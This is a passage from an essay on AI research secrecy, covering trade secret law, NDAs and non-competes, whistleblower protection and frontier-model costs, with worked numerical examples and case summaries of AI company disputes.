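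Fromer and Bambauer can both be right, because Fromer is mainly concerned with what customers can see and Bambauer with what hackers and staff can take. An online service hides weights and code from customers at almost no extra cost, and nobody can memorise them. But a data mixture recipe may fit on a page, and an engineer would remember the main lessons from many failed experiments. Training ideas can be even shorter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. The research organisation RAND says such insights are also spread across code, documents and conversations, which makes them much harder to contain than weights.

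Repeal would therefore mainly affect short ideas like these. But Fromer warns that "the absence of trade secrecy protection does not mean free and public availability". A company that loses protection might give up the research, take a patent, or carry on and spend more on secrecy. She suggests that this spending might help smaller competitors, because large companies would have less money for research. That seems doubtful in AI, because small companies would also have to pay for security, and they have fewer products to spread the cost over.

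### The worked example with security added

Risch considers a rule much like repeal, under which contract and tort law remain but competitors face no other liability for taking a secret. A sensible company spends money on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. If it can't sue, it loses more from each theft, so it spends more on prevention. Competitors then have to spend more to get in, which leads to a wasteful arms race. Risch also accepts that companies would file more patents, so he does not expect all of them to hide their work.

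The earlier example of a method that earns an extra $100 million a year for three years can show when each response makes sense. It assumed a yearly leak chance of 0.2 under current law and 0.5 after repeal. Now suppose the company can spend $40 million at the start on security that halves the leak chance. After repeal, the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and guarded secrecy is worth, in millions of dollars:

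100 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²) − 40 ≈ 191

Suppose also that the company could get a patent that preserves 60% of the profit, or $180 million.

| | Under current law | After repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without extra security | $244m | $175m |
| Secrecy with $40m of security | $231m | $191m |
| Patent | $180m | $180m |

Under current law, the company keeps the method secret and does not buy the extra security, because it would cost more than it saved. After repeal, the company buys the security and publishes nothing. It would choose the patent, as supporters of repeal hope, only if it could not buy more security. Repeal costs the company $53 million, mostly for security. Competitors gain a little, because even with the extra security the secret is slightly more likely to leak than under current law.

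Small changes would reverse this result. If the security cost more than $51 million, or cut the leak chance only to 0.3, the company would take the patent. But if the same $40 million protected four equally valuable methods, guarded secrecy would be worth $221 million per method. The company would then buy the security even under current law, and repeal would change neither its security nor its decision to hide the methods.

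Suppose a company simply publishes a paper, and competitors need six months to start using what they read. The company earns $50 million before they catch up. The paper may also help it hire people and impress investors. Without a patent, these benefits would have to be worth more than $141 million for publishing to beat guarded secrecy after repeal, and few papers are worth that much to the company that writes them.

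If competitors would independently have the method working in six months anyway, secrecy also earns only $50 million, and security cannot stop them from having the same idea. Even a small gain in reputation then makes the paper worthwhile. This is already true today, because independent discovery is legal. Repeal would lead companies to publish without a patent mainly when departing staff are the biggest threat to secrecy and security cannot do much about them.

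Repeal looks best when the company can both patent a method and publish a paper on it. After repeal, doing both is better for the company than guarding the method as a secret if the paper is worth more than $11 million to it. Under current law, the paper would have to be worth more than $64 million. Repeal could therefore produce both a patent and a readable paper if the patent is reasonably strong, but patents on methods used inside a closed data centre rarely are.

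### How a company would hide its research

The cheapest precaution is to tell fewer people. Suppose twenty employees know a method and each is equally likely to leak it. If the total chance of a leak is 0.5 a year, as in the example, each employee has about a 3.4% chance of leaking it in a given year. If only eight people knew, the total chance would fall to about 0.24, nearly the same as with the $40 million of security. This assumes that all leaks come from staff and that one leak does not make another more likely. However, the other twelve employees could no longer use the method or improve it.

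A company could also divide its research so that nobody sees all of it. Risch lists rules against copying information, or ever assembling it in one place, among the steps companies take when they don't trust ordinary precautions. The team that chooses the training data might not know how the model's layers connect, and the team that designs the layers might see only test scores. That would reduce what any one person could take to a competitor, but it would also slow down research, since a change to the data may work only with a certain design, and only someone who knows about both would notice.

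Risch also suggests paying employees more than they could gain by taking the secret elsewhere. An AI company might do this with shares that staff lose if they leave early. But the company has to keep everyone who knows the method, while a competitor has to persuade only one of them. If a competitor would pay $5 million for the method, the company might have to offer a similar amount to each of the twenty, or $100 million in all, which is another reason to tell only eight.

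Partnerships with universities would probably suffer as well, some more than others. *Position* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, 2026) describes a university team that wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of real conversations from an online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months, mainly about what the researchers could publish. The company first claimed ownership of all the results and methods. The final contract let the university publish the model's design and training code but kept any model trained on the company's data private. The company had thirty days to check a paper for confidential information and could ask to delay publication by up to ninety days if the work might be patentable.

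Bergemann and colleagues propose this division as a standard contract, and it might still work well after abolition. Training happens on the company's own computers and the trained weights stay there, so the company need not rely only on a promise of silence. But they assume that the science alone gives a company no competitive advantage. That may be true for a marketplace whose most valuable asset is its data, but not for a frontier laboratory, which would be showing its visitors the methods it wants to hide. If it could not bind them to secrecy, it would probably invite fewer academics or let them see less.

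### What would show which prediction is right?

If repeal brought research into the open, companies' reports on new frontier models should start to include details they now leave out, such as the architecture and how the company chose its training data. Papers should appear sooner after a company first uses a method. More patent applications should cover training methods rather than products that use AI. The total number of papers would again be a poor measure of openness.

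If companies hid their work better instead, they would probably spend a growing share of their research budgets on security, give fewer employees access to each project, and make more of employees' pay depend on staying. They would probably also write fewer joint papers with universities, or limit them to less sensitive subjects. Much of this information is confidential, so a legislature that wanted to know how companies had responded might have to require them to start reporting it to a regulator before the law changed.

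Security spending could also rise for other reasons, such as fear of foreign spies. Researchers could test this better by comparing laboratories of the same company in different countries, as Risch's client allowed him to do for China and the United States. If one country repealed its law and the extra precautions appeared only there, repeal would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare types of secret, since precautions around short training ideas should change much more than those around model weights, which companies have to guard against hackers with or without the law.

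A company can restrict access to a project within days, but its patent applications usually stay confidential for eighteen months. Even if repeal eventually led to more disclosure, most of the changes visible in the first year would probably be new access restrictions.

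## What would change for researchers if NDAs could not be enforced?

Ending the enforcement of NDAs would first affect researchers who want to change jobs, criticise an employer or share what they know, because NDAs bind individuals. Repealing trade secret law would mainly affect what companies can do to one another. If NDAs could not be enforced, whether the public could read more research would depend on what researchers did with their new freedom and how their employers reacted.

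### Changing jobs

An NDA leaves a researcher free to work for anyone, and critics of non-competes often recommend NDAs as a milder alternative. Hrdy and Seaman (2024), in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, think many are more restrictive than they look. They collected 446 confidentiality agreements disclosed in federal trade secret lawsuits from the first year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. About 97% covered "confidential" information in general, whereas 77% mentioned trade secrets. Nearly 40% made no exceptions, even for information that was already public. Only 4% exempted the employee's general skills and experience, which trade secret law leaves employees free to use.

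About 93% of the agreements Hrdy and Seaman studied had no time limit, whereas 86% of the non-competes in an earlier study by Seaman lasted two years or less. And 88% barred employees from using the information as well as disclosing it. The ban on use matters a lot for researchers. Suppose an engineer changes jobs after learning that a certain way of filtering data wastes money. She can avoid telling her new colleagues, but she can hardly avoid using what she learned in her own work. If her old contract treats the lesson as confidential, she breaches it just by doing her new job well. Almost half of the agreements also let the employer recover its legal fees after a breach, so an engineer in this position might reasonably decide not to change jobs. Hrdy and Seaman conclude that broad NDAs can work like non-competes, without the limits on time and place that courts usually require of non-competes.

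Courts sometimes treat a very broad NDA as an unlawful non-compete. A California appeals court did so in 2020 with a contract that covered practically any information usable in securities trading, because it would have kept a trader out of his profession for life. Most courts still start by assuming that an NDA is valid, but many frontier laboratories are in California, where the broadest agreements may already be unenforceable.

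The sample comes from lawsuits, and companies that write very broad contracts may be quicker to sue, as Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge. Only about 12% of the employees in the underlying material were technical or engineering staff, and the cases date from years before ChatGPT. The study describes the contracts' terms, so it cannot show how many people turned down a job because of one.

### What the evidence on non-competes shows

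Economists know much more about non-competes than about NDAs, because states have changed their non-compete laws at different times. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do.

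Stronger enforcement of noncompetes also seems to reduce innovation. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei studied changes in state law between 1991 and 2014 and found that an average increase in enforceability led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the following ten years. Some of this drop could come from companies switching to secrecy, since a company that can keep its staff has less need for patents.

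Employers can cite Jeffers (2024), *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, which used job histories from LinkedIn to study changes in state law. When non-competes became easier to enforce, fewer people left their jobs and fewer new companies started in knowledge-intensive industries, but established companies in those industries invested more. Non-competes seem to encourage investment at the expense of people who might have started a competitor.

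Some employers use the inevitable disclosure doctrine to keep former staff out of rival jobs. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, found that inventors' patenting suffered in states that adopted it. Their results fit better with the idea that inventors who cannot easily leave put less effort into work that outsiders can see, because they have less reason to impress other employers. The data did not support the explanation they had expected, that ideas stopped mixing because people stopped changing jobs. Papers also impress other employers, so the doctrine might reduce publishing too.

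Supporters of free movement often cite California, which has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried know-how between companies. Barnett and Sichelman (2020) reply in *The Case for Noncompetes* that differences in the law cannot explain why the two regions diverged. The state-by-state studies are better evidence because they do not rely on comparing two regions that differed in many other ways.

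This evidence on non-competes applies imperfectly to NDAs. California lets engineers change jobs freely but still enforces NDAs and trade secret law, so Silicon Valley grew up with both. Its history suggests that companies will keep investing in research when staff can leave but cannot legally take secrets with them. It doesn't show what would happen if staff could legally take those secrets. Broad NDAs that keep people out of jobs are fairly similar to non-competes, so ending their enforcement would probably increase movement between employers. Ending enforcement of narrow NDAs that cover only trade secrets would do little by itself, since trade secret law would still apply.

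A rule that only tells courts to ignore NDAs might also change less than intended. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, surveyed American workers and found that those who had signed non-competes were less likely to leave for a competitor, even in states that do not enforce them. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, makes a similar point about NDAs, which it says cover more than half of American workers. People who have signed one may stay in their jobs or keep quiet even if a court would not enforce it. A legislature that wanted researchers to feel free to leave or speak would have to stop companies from putting these clauses in contracts, or at least make them tell staff that the clauses have no force.

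### DeepMind's paid non-competes

Companies that could not rely on NDAs might turn to non-competes where the law allows them. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind barred some employees, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals for months after they quit, and that some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

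A year of paid leave under a non-compete protects secrets even if the researcher then tells her next employer everything, because much of it will be out of date. Unlike with an NDA, the company only has to notice that she has started work at a competitor, not prove that she disclosed anything. A year's pay may be small compared with the value of a good training method. If Britain stopped enforcing NDAs but kept enforcing non-competes, DeepMind would have a reason to put more people on leave for longer, and researchers could end up less free to move than they are now.

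That could not happen in California, which in 2023 extended its ban to non-competes signed elsewhere. According to TechRepublic, some of DeepMind's British researchers were considering a move there to get out of their non-competes. In the rest of the United States, the rules vary by state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban on most non-competes in 2024, but a court blocked it and the agency gave up on it in September 2025.

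### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies are increasingly suing over departing staff, and the cases so far suggest that the law is better at protecting files than at controlling what people remember. According to Claims Journal, xAI's failed suit against OpenAI came to centre on a presentation that an engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was falling behind and so wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Judge Lin was not persuaded, since employers routinely ask candidates about their past work.

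The ruling protected OpenAI, but in June 2026 xAI was suing Li separately. He denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI said he had never worked there. A researcher who reads about this case might well conclude that changing jobs is riskier for her than for the company that hires her. Making her NDA unenforceable would remove only part of that risk.

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. It alleges that one of them kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. In November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of obtaining plans for an unreleased device by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies using him to get the plans. Apple's case is set for trial in July 2027, according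 to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

The dispute between Apple and OpenAI is about consumer devices rather than AI research, but it is relevant to NDAs. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 400 people had moved from Apple to OpenAI, so legal protection for secrets does not stop people from moving in large numbers. OpenAI also complains that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then makes it hard for them to separate work files from personal ones when they leave. If that is true, almost anyone who leaves still has some Apple files and could face an accusation. Ending NDA enforcement would not help these people much, because downloading or keeping an employer's files can break other laws.

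### Criticising a company

The best-known fight over AI contracts was mainly about non-disparagement, not secrets. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions.

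The agreement also forbade people to reveal its terms, which remained a problem after OpenAI backed down. A former employee commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had received an email lifting the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. They had to ask OpenAI for permission to say they were free to speak. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, though most of these cases were unconfirmed.

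The main part of OpenAI's agreement was a promise not to criticise, which is not an NDA, so it would have survived if courts had stopped enforcing only NDAs. OpenAI could also threaten, without suing, to take back employees' equity or stop them from selling it. If it had done either, an employee would have had to sue for her shares, even if courts would not enforce the agreement.

Still, NDAs may do more to keep safety concerns private than non-disparagement agreements do. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to the evaluation group METR pointed out under the same post that confidentiality agreements already cover anything a person observed inside a company. Non-disparagement agreements therefore matter only for remarks based on public information. The same comment listed pressures that would remain whatever the contract law. A laboratory might become less willing to collaborate with a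 critic, or might make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Some evidence suggests that people speak up more when the law limits such agreements. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* that employees posted more negative reviews of their employers after their states restricted NDAs about unlawful conduct at work. Those reviews are mostly about bad managers and harassment, so they are weak evidence of whether researchers would reveal technical information.

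### What whistleblower law covers

Suppose an engineer finds that her company's new model can plan damaging cyberattacks and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. The company intends to release it anyway, which may be legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025) use a similar example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* to show how little protection she would have.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed in court under seal. An engineer who reports legal conduct has no immunity. Even if the conduct is illegal, the Act protects her only from claims under trade secret law. Her employer might still sue her for breaking her NDA, although a court could refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower. The immunity also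 does not stop her employer from firing her.

California's general whistleblower statute forbids retaliation, but again only against people who report violations of law. The state tried to fill this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to a suitable person inside the company, and the company cannot use a contract to stop them. However, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, and the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 probably does not protect the engineer's report if she works on training speed and found the problem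 by chance, or if she expects the attacks to cost $50 million.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help her more. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that similar wording has protected federal employees for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, so it is partly meant to protect secrets. No contract could waive these rights.

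Congress had not passed the bill as a separate law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered almost the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), so the whistleblower protections still depended on an unfinished negotiation.

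The table below compares current California law with a rule that would end NDA enforcement but keep trade secret law.

| What the employee reveals | To whom | Now | If courts stopped enforcing NDAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the company broke the law | A government official, in confidence | Mostly protected | Also safe from a contract claim |
| A serious danger that breaks no law | A government official, in confidence | Protected only for some safety staff and catastrophic risks | Safe from a contract claim, but perhaps not from a trade secret claim |
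| The same danger | A journalist | Generally unprotected | Allowed only if it reveals no trade secret |
| A low opinion of the company, based on public facts | Anyone | Allowed, unless she signed a non-disparagement agreement | The same |
| A secret training method | Everyone, in a paper | Unprotected | Still misappropriation |

The Grassley bill would mainly change the second row. Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. These limits are deliberate, because the bill is meant to get information to officials without giving it to competitors. Better whistleblower laws are therefore a good answer to the complaint that NDAs hide dangers, but they don't help a researcher who simply thinks a method should be published.

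### The employers' case

AI companies have good reason to keep some information confidential even when it may not be a trade secret, such as customers' private conversations with a model or a partner's unpublished data. If NDAs became unenforceable only for AI research, companies could still use them to protect most of this information, but some research results may also need to stay confidential. For example, a company may need its staff to keep quiet about a newly discovered way to defeat a model's safeguards until it has fixed the problem.

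LawAI warns that if a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could get their competitors' weights and algorithmic secrets just by hiring somebody with access. The same objection applies to ending both NDAs and trade secret law. If a company spent $30 million on experiments to find a training method, a rival could offer one of the company's engineers $5 million to change jobs and explain it. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* accepts that companies have an important interest in keeping such information secret, but argues that other laws already protect their most valuable information. That is a good argument against broad NDAs under current law, but it fails if a legislature repeals trade secret law as well.

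Researchers whom several companies want to hire can demand high pay for agreeing to stay silent, so the usual case for protecting employees from harsh contracts is also weaker here. But OpenAI presented its agreement when people were leaving and had already earned their equity, so even very sought-after staff had little power to bargain. Employers' interests justify a promise, made before the job starts, to keep specific technical information private for as long as it is actually secret, but they don't justify what OpenAI did. Hrdy and Seaman would keep NDAs that contain such a promise and would make employers justify anything broader.

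### Why movement does not put research in the open

When an engineer changes jobs and explains a method to her new colleagues, a second company learns it, but students, university researchers and everyone else still don't know it. Job changes and publication are easy to confuse because both spread knowledge, but a company may respond to them quite differently.

Researchers in California can move freely between employers, but this has not kept AI companies open about their research. The state's courts refused to enforce non-competes both in the 2010s, when companies published freely, and after the same companies stopped doing so. Researchers now frequently move between OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and must take some of what they know with them, yet the details of frontier training methods are harder to find in print than they were in 2020. This shows that the risk of losing staff to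 a competitor is not enough to make a company publish. Removing NDAs and trade secret protection could still lead to more publication, since both were in force throughout.

Suppose a method earns a company an extra $100 million a year because none of its five rivals has it, and each rival that learns it reduces this profit by $20 million. If an engineer takes the method to one rival, the company still earns an extra $80 million a year from it. Publishing would eliminate that profit, so the company has a strong reason to keep the method from the other four.

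| Rivals that already know the method | Extra profit per year | Yearly loss from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | $80m | $80m |
| 3 | $40m | $40m |
| 4 | $20m | $20m |
| 5 | $0 | $0 |

If researchers keep moving between companies, a company has less to lose by publishing. Once four or five rivals know a method, the company might well publish it to gain some credit or attract new staff. Freer movement could therefore eventually lead to more papers, but they would probably come late and describe methods that every large laboratory already uses. The companies might also prefer to keep such methods among themselves, since a paper would help start-ups and foreign competitors catch up. The figures don't include anything else a company might lose by publishing, so they make publishing look a little more attractive than it is.

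Employers would also react before anyone left. As the previous section described, a company that cannot stop its staff from talking can share its secrets with fewer of them. This would slow the spread of knowledge between companies and leave fewer people able to write a good paper if the company later decided to publish.

Researchers themselves might press harder for permission to publish if Contigiani and colleagues are right that people who can change jobs care more about impressing other employers. But employers would have a reason to refuse, because papers also show competitors whom to poach. And a researcher who can explain her best work in a job interview does not need a paper to prove that she did it. Pressure from researchers will probably achieve little while all the leading laboratories have similar rules on publishing.

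Individual researchers could also publish without their employer's consent, which seems a likelier route to openness than companies choosing to publish more. If a legislature ended both NDAs and trade secret claims, one person could make a method public. If each of the twenty employees in the earlier example had a 3% chance of posting it online in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 46%. Telling only eight people would cut this to about 22%, which is still a serious risk for a company that hopes to keep the secret for three years.

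The 3% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower. An engineer who posts a method can no longer offer it to a rival for $5 million, and if she joins the rival first, her new employer will want her to keep the method secret. A current employee who posts it may lose her job. The people most likely to publish are those who are moving to universities, have already made enough money, or believe strongly in open research.

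Researchers' posts would often contain much less than a paper. They could describe the method in their own words, but copyright and computer crime laws would still stop them from taking the code and the experimental records. Readers would get a description of the method, as in the Transformer patent, without the results that would persuade them to try it. The company could then publish the missing evidence without losing much of its advantage, because its rivals would already have read the post and would have the money to test the idea.

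## Do companies need secrecy to recover the cost of frontier models?

The main economic argument against abolition is that companies will not do research if rivals may copy the results at once, and then there will be nothing to keep secret or publish. A company pays for research up front, often without knowing whether it will work. If an engineer then posts the resulting training method online, rivals can copy it for much less than it cost to develop. They can charge a price that covers only their running costs, and the company that did the research cannot match that price and still recover what it spent.

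Patents rest on the same reasoning, which is sound. It is less clear how much of an AI company's income depends on trade secret law rather than on advantages that would survive repeal, such as its computers, customers and head start.

### What frontier research costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimated that the cost of a final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 frontier models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's more recent data, puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. These estimates include energy and wear on the chips, but not staff or the experiments that came before the run.

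Those experiments cost more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to testing ideas at different scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models it never released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for an estimated 23% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12% of Z.ai's.

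This split makes the argument for secrecy stronger than the cost of a training run alone suggests. A rival that learns OpenAI's recipe still has to pay for its own training run, but it can skip many of the experiments that produced the recipe. If it could skip all of them, it would pay about a tenth of what OpenAI paid. In practice it would save less, because it would have to generate its own data and adapt the recipe to its own systems.

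If imitators save this much, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its Hailuo models are excluded, although that figure is probably somewhat too low. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is fair because it covers only three companies.

Total spending is much larger. Epoch AI lists $4.1 billion of research computing and $2.9 billion of staff costs for Anthropic in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year and spent $34 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors covered the difference at both companies.

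Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, after paying for its research. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in those three months, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

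So at least one frontier company, Anthropic, can now roughly cover its costs from sales. But it does so under current law, and it has committed to spending far more. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure".

### The worked example with research costs added

In the worked example so far, the company already has its method, which earns an extra $100 million a year for three years as long as nobody else has it. Suppose instead that the company must first spend $200 million to find the method.

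Under current law, keeping the method secret is worth $244 million on average, which is $44 million more than the research costs, so the company does the research. After repeal, if the best patent it can get is worth $180 million, its best option is to keep the method secret with extra security, which is worth $191 million. That is $9 million less than the research costs, so the company does not do the research. If it could get a patent worth $210 million, it would do the research, patent the method and gain $10 million, and everyone could read the patent.

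| Cost of the research | Current law | After repeal, patent worth $180m | After repeal, patent worth $210m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Goes ahead, secret | Goes ahead, secret | Goes ahead, published |
| $200m | Goes ahead, secret | Does not happen | Goes ahead, published |
| $230m | Goes ahead, secret | Does not happen | Does not happen |
| $260m | Does not happen | Does not happen | Does not happen |

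The example supports the argument for secrecy, but only for some research. With the weaker patent, repeal prevents projects that cost between $191 million and $244 million. Cheaper projects are still profitable after repeal, and more expensive ones would lose money even with secrecy.

Many training ideas earn far more than they cost to find, but those earnings also have to cover the searches that fail. If a company spends $20 million on each search and one in ten succeeds, it spends $200 million on average for each method it finds, and the figures above apply again. Repeal could therefore matter more often than the cost of the successful searches alone would suggest.

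The example also includes only the company's loss when its own method leaks. After repeal, its rivals' methods would leak too, and it could use them without paying for the experiments. A company that makes few discoveries might gain more than it lost. The leading companies would probably lose more than they gained, and they do much of the research that others copy.

### What keeps customers paying?

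A company whose training method became known to rivals would still have most of what its customers pay for, including its data centres. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's first filing, about 70% of which it cannot cancel. The contracts give Anthropic capacity that a start-up could not easily get. They also make it more vulnerable to copying, because it must pay for the capacity even if cheaper rivals push down its prices.

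But the need for computing power does not keep every rival out. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and all the leading laboratories together probably used less than half (Epoch AI). Several other companies therefore have enough chips to use a leaked method well.

Customers are another advantage. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year, and a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Their use of AI is growing fast, but they may not be loyal, because a business can often switch to another company's model fairly easily, although it may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. An AI company can also learn from how customers use its model, where its privacy promises allow this, and a rival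 can't get that data by hiring one of its engineers.

Model weights are the asset whose loss would hurt a company most, because a rival with the weights could sell the same model without paying for the experiments or the training run. But weights are not what advocates of open research most want published. A legislature could repeal protection for methods and keep it for weights.

That leaves speed and algorithmic secrets, which are hard to separate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, the company that finds new methods fastest has the advantage, and leaks of last year's methods matter less. But a rival that learned the best method for automating research would become faster too.

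### What companies say protects their inventions

Surveys of companies give some support to the argument for secrecy. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories which methods had effectively protected the returns from their inventions. For new products, the laboratories rated lead time (selling something before rivals can match it) as effective for about 53% of inventions, secrecy for 51% and patents for 35%. For new processes, the figures were 51% for secrecy, 38% for lead time and 23% for patents. The process figures are more relevant to AI training methods, which are closer to processes than to products.

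The survey dates from 1994, but later studies found similar results. *Protecting Innovation Through Trade Secrets and Patents* (European Union Intellectual Property Office, 2017) found that innovative companies used trade secrets more than patents in every member state. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used a large American survey covering 2008 to 2015 and found that companies considered patents less important than trade secrets, trademarks or copyright.

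These answers show that companies depend on secrecy, but not that they depend on trade secret law. A manufacturer that keeps its process hidden inside its factory would call secrecy effective even if it never relied on the law. The surveys also cover inventions that companies went ahead with, so we cannot use them to learn which projects companies would have abandoned under weaker protection. Ivan Png's finding that larger companies spent more on research after states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act is more direct evidence that the law matters.

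### How long does a lead last?

If rivals catch up quickly anyway, the law has less to protect. One way to estimate a frontier company's lead is to measure how far its models are ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

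The lead therefore seems to be between three months and a year. It is probably closer to a year for practical work, because a developer can match a benchmark score without matching everything customers value. The leading companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so the gap between release dates understates their lead.

This is much shorter than the three years in the worked example. If rivals would find an equally good method within a year whatever the law, the method is worth $100 million with or without legal protection, because the example assumes that a loss of secrecy takes effect at the start of the following year. Repeal would then not affect the company's decision, and it would do the research only if it cost less than $100 million.

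But even when a model's lead lasts only a few months, the secrets behind it may last longer. A rival may reach the same score by a different route, or by spending more on computing, without ever learning the leader's data mixture. A secret can also be useful for several successive models. Nobody outside the companies knows how long a typical algorithmic secret lasts.

Even a short lead may let a company recover the cost of a training run. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its spending on computing and infrastructure by about $7 billion. That surplus was many times the cost of the most expensive known training run, though it also had to cover staff and other costs, and Anthropic would have earned much of it even if a rival had matched its best model. In a market this large, a company may earn back what it spent in only a few months, whereas a small developer with few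 customers might need years.

### Distillation

A rival can shorten that lead through distillation, by sending the stronger model many questions and training a cheaper model to produce similar answers. The rival does not learn how the stronger model was trained, but it gets some of the results of that training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot had.

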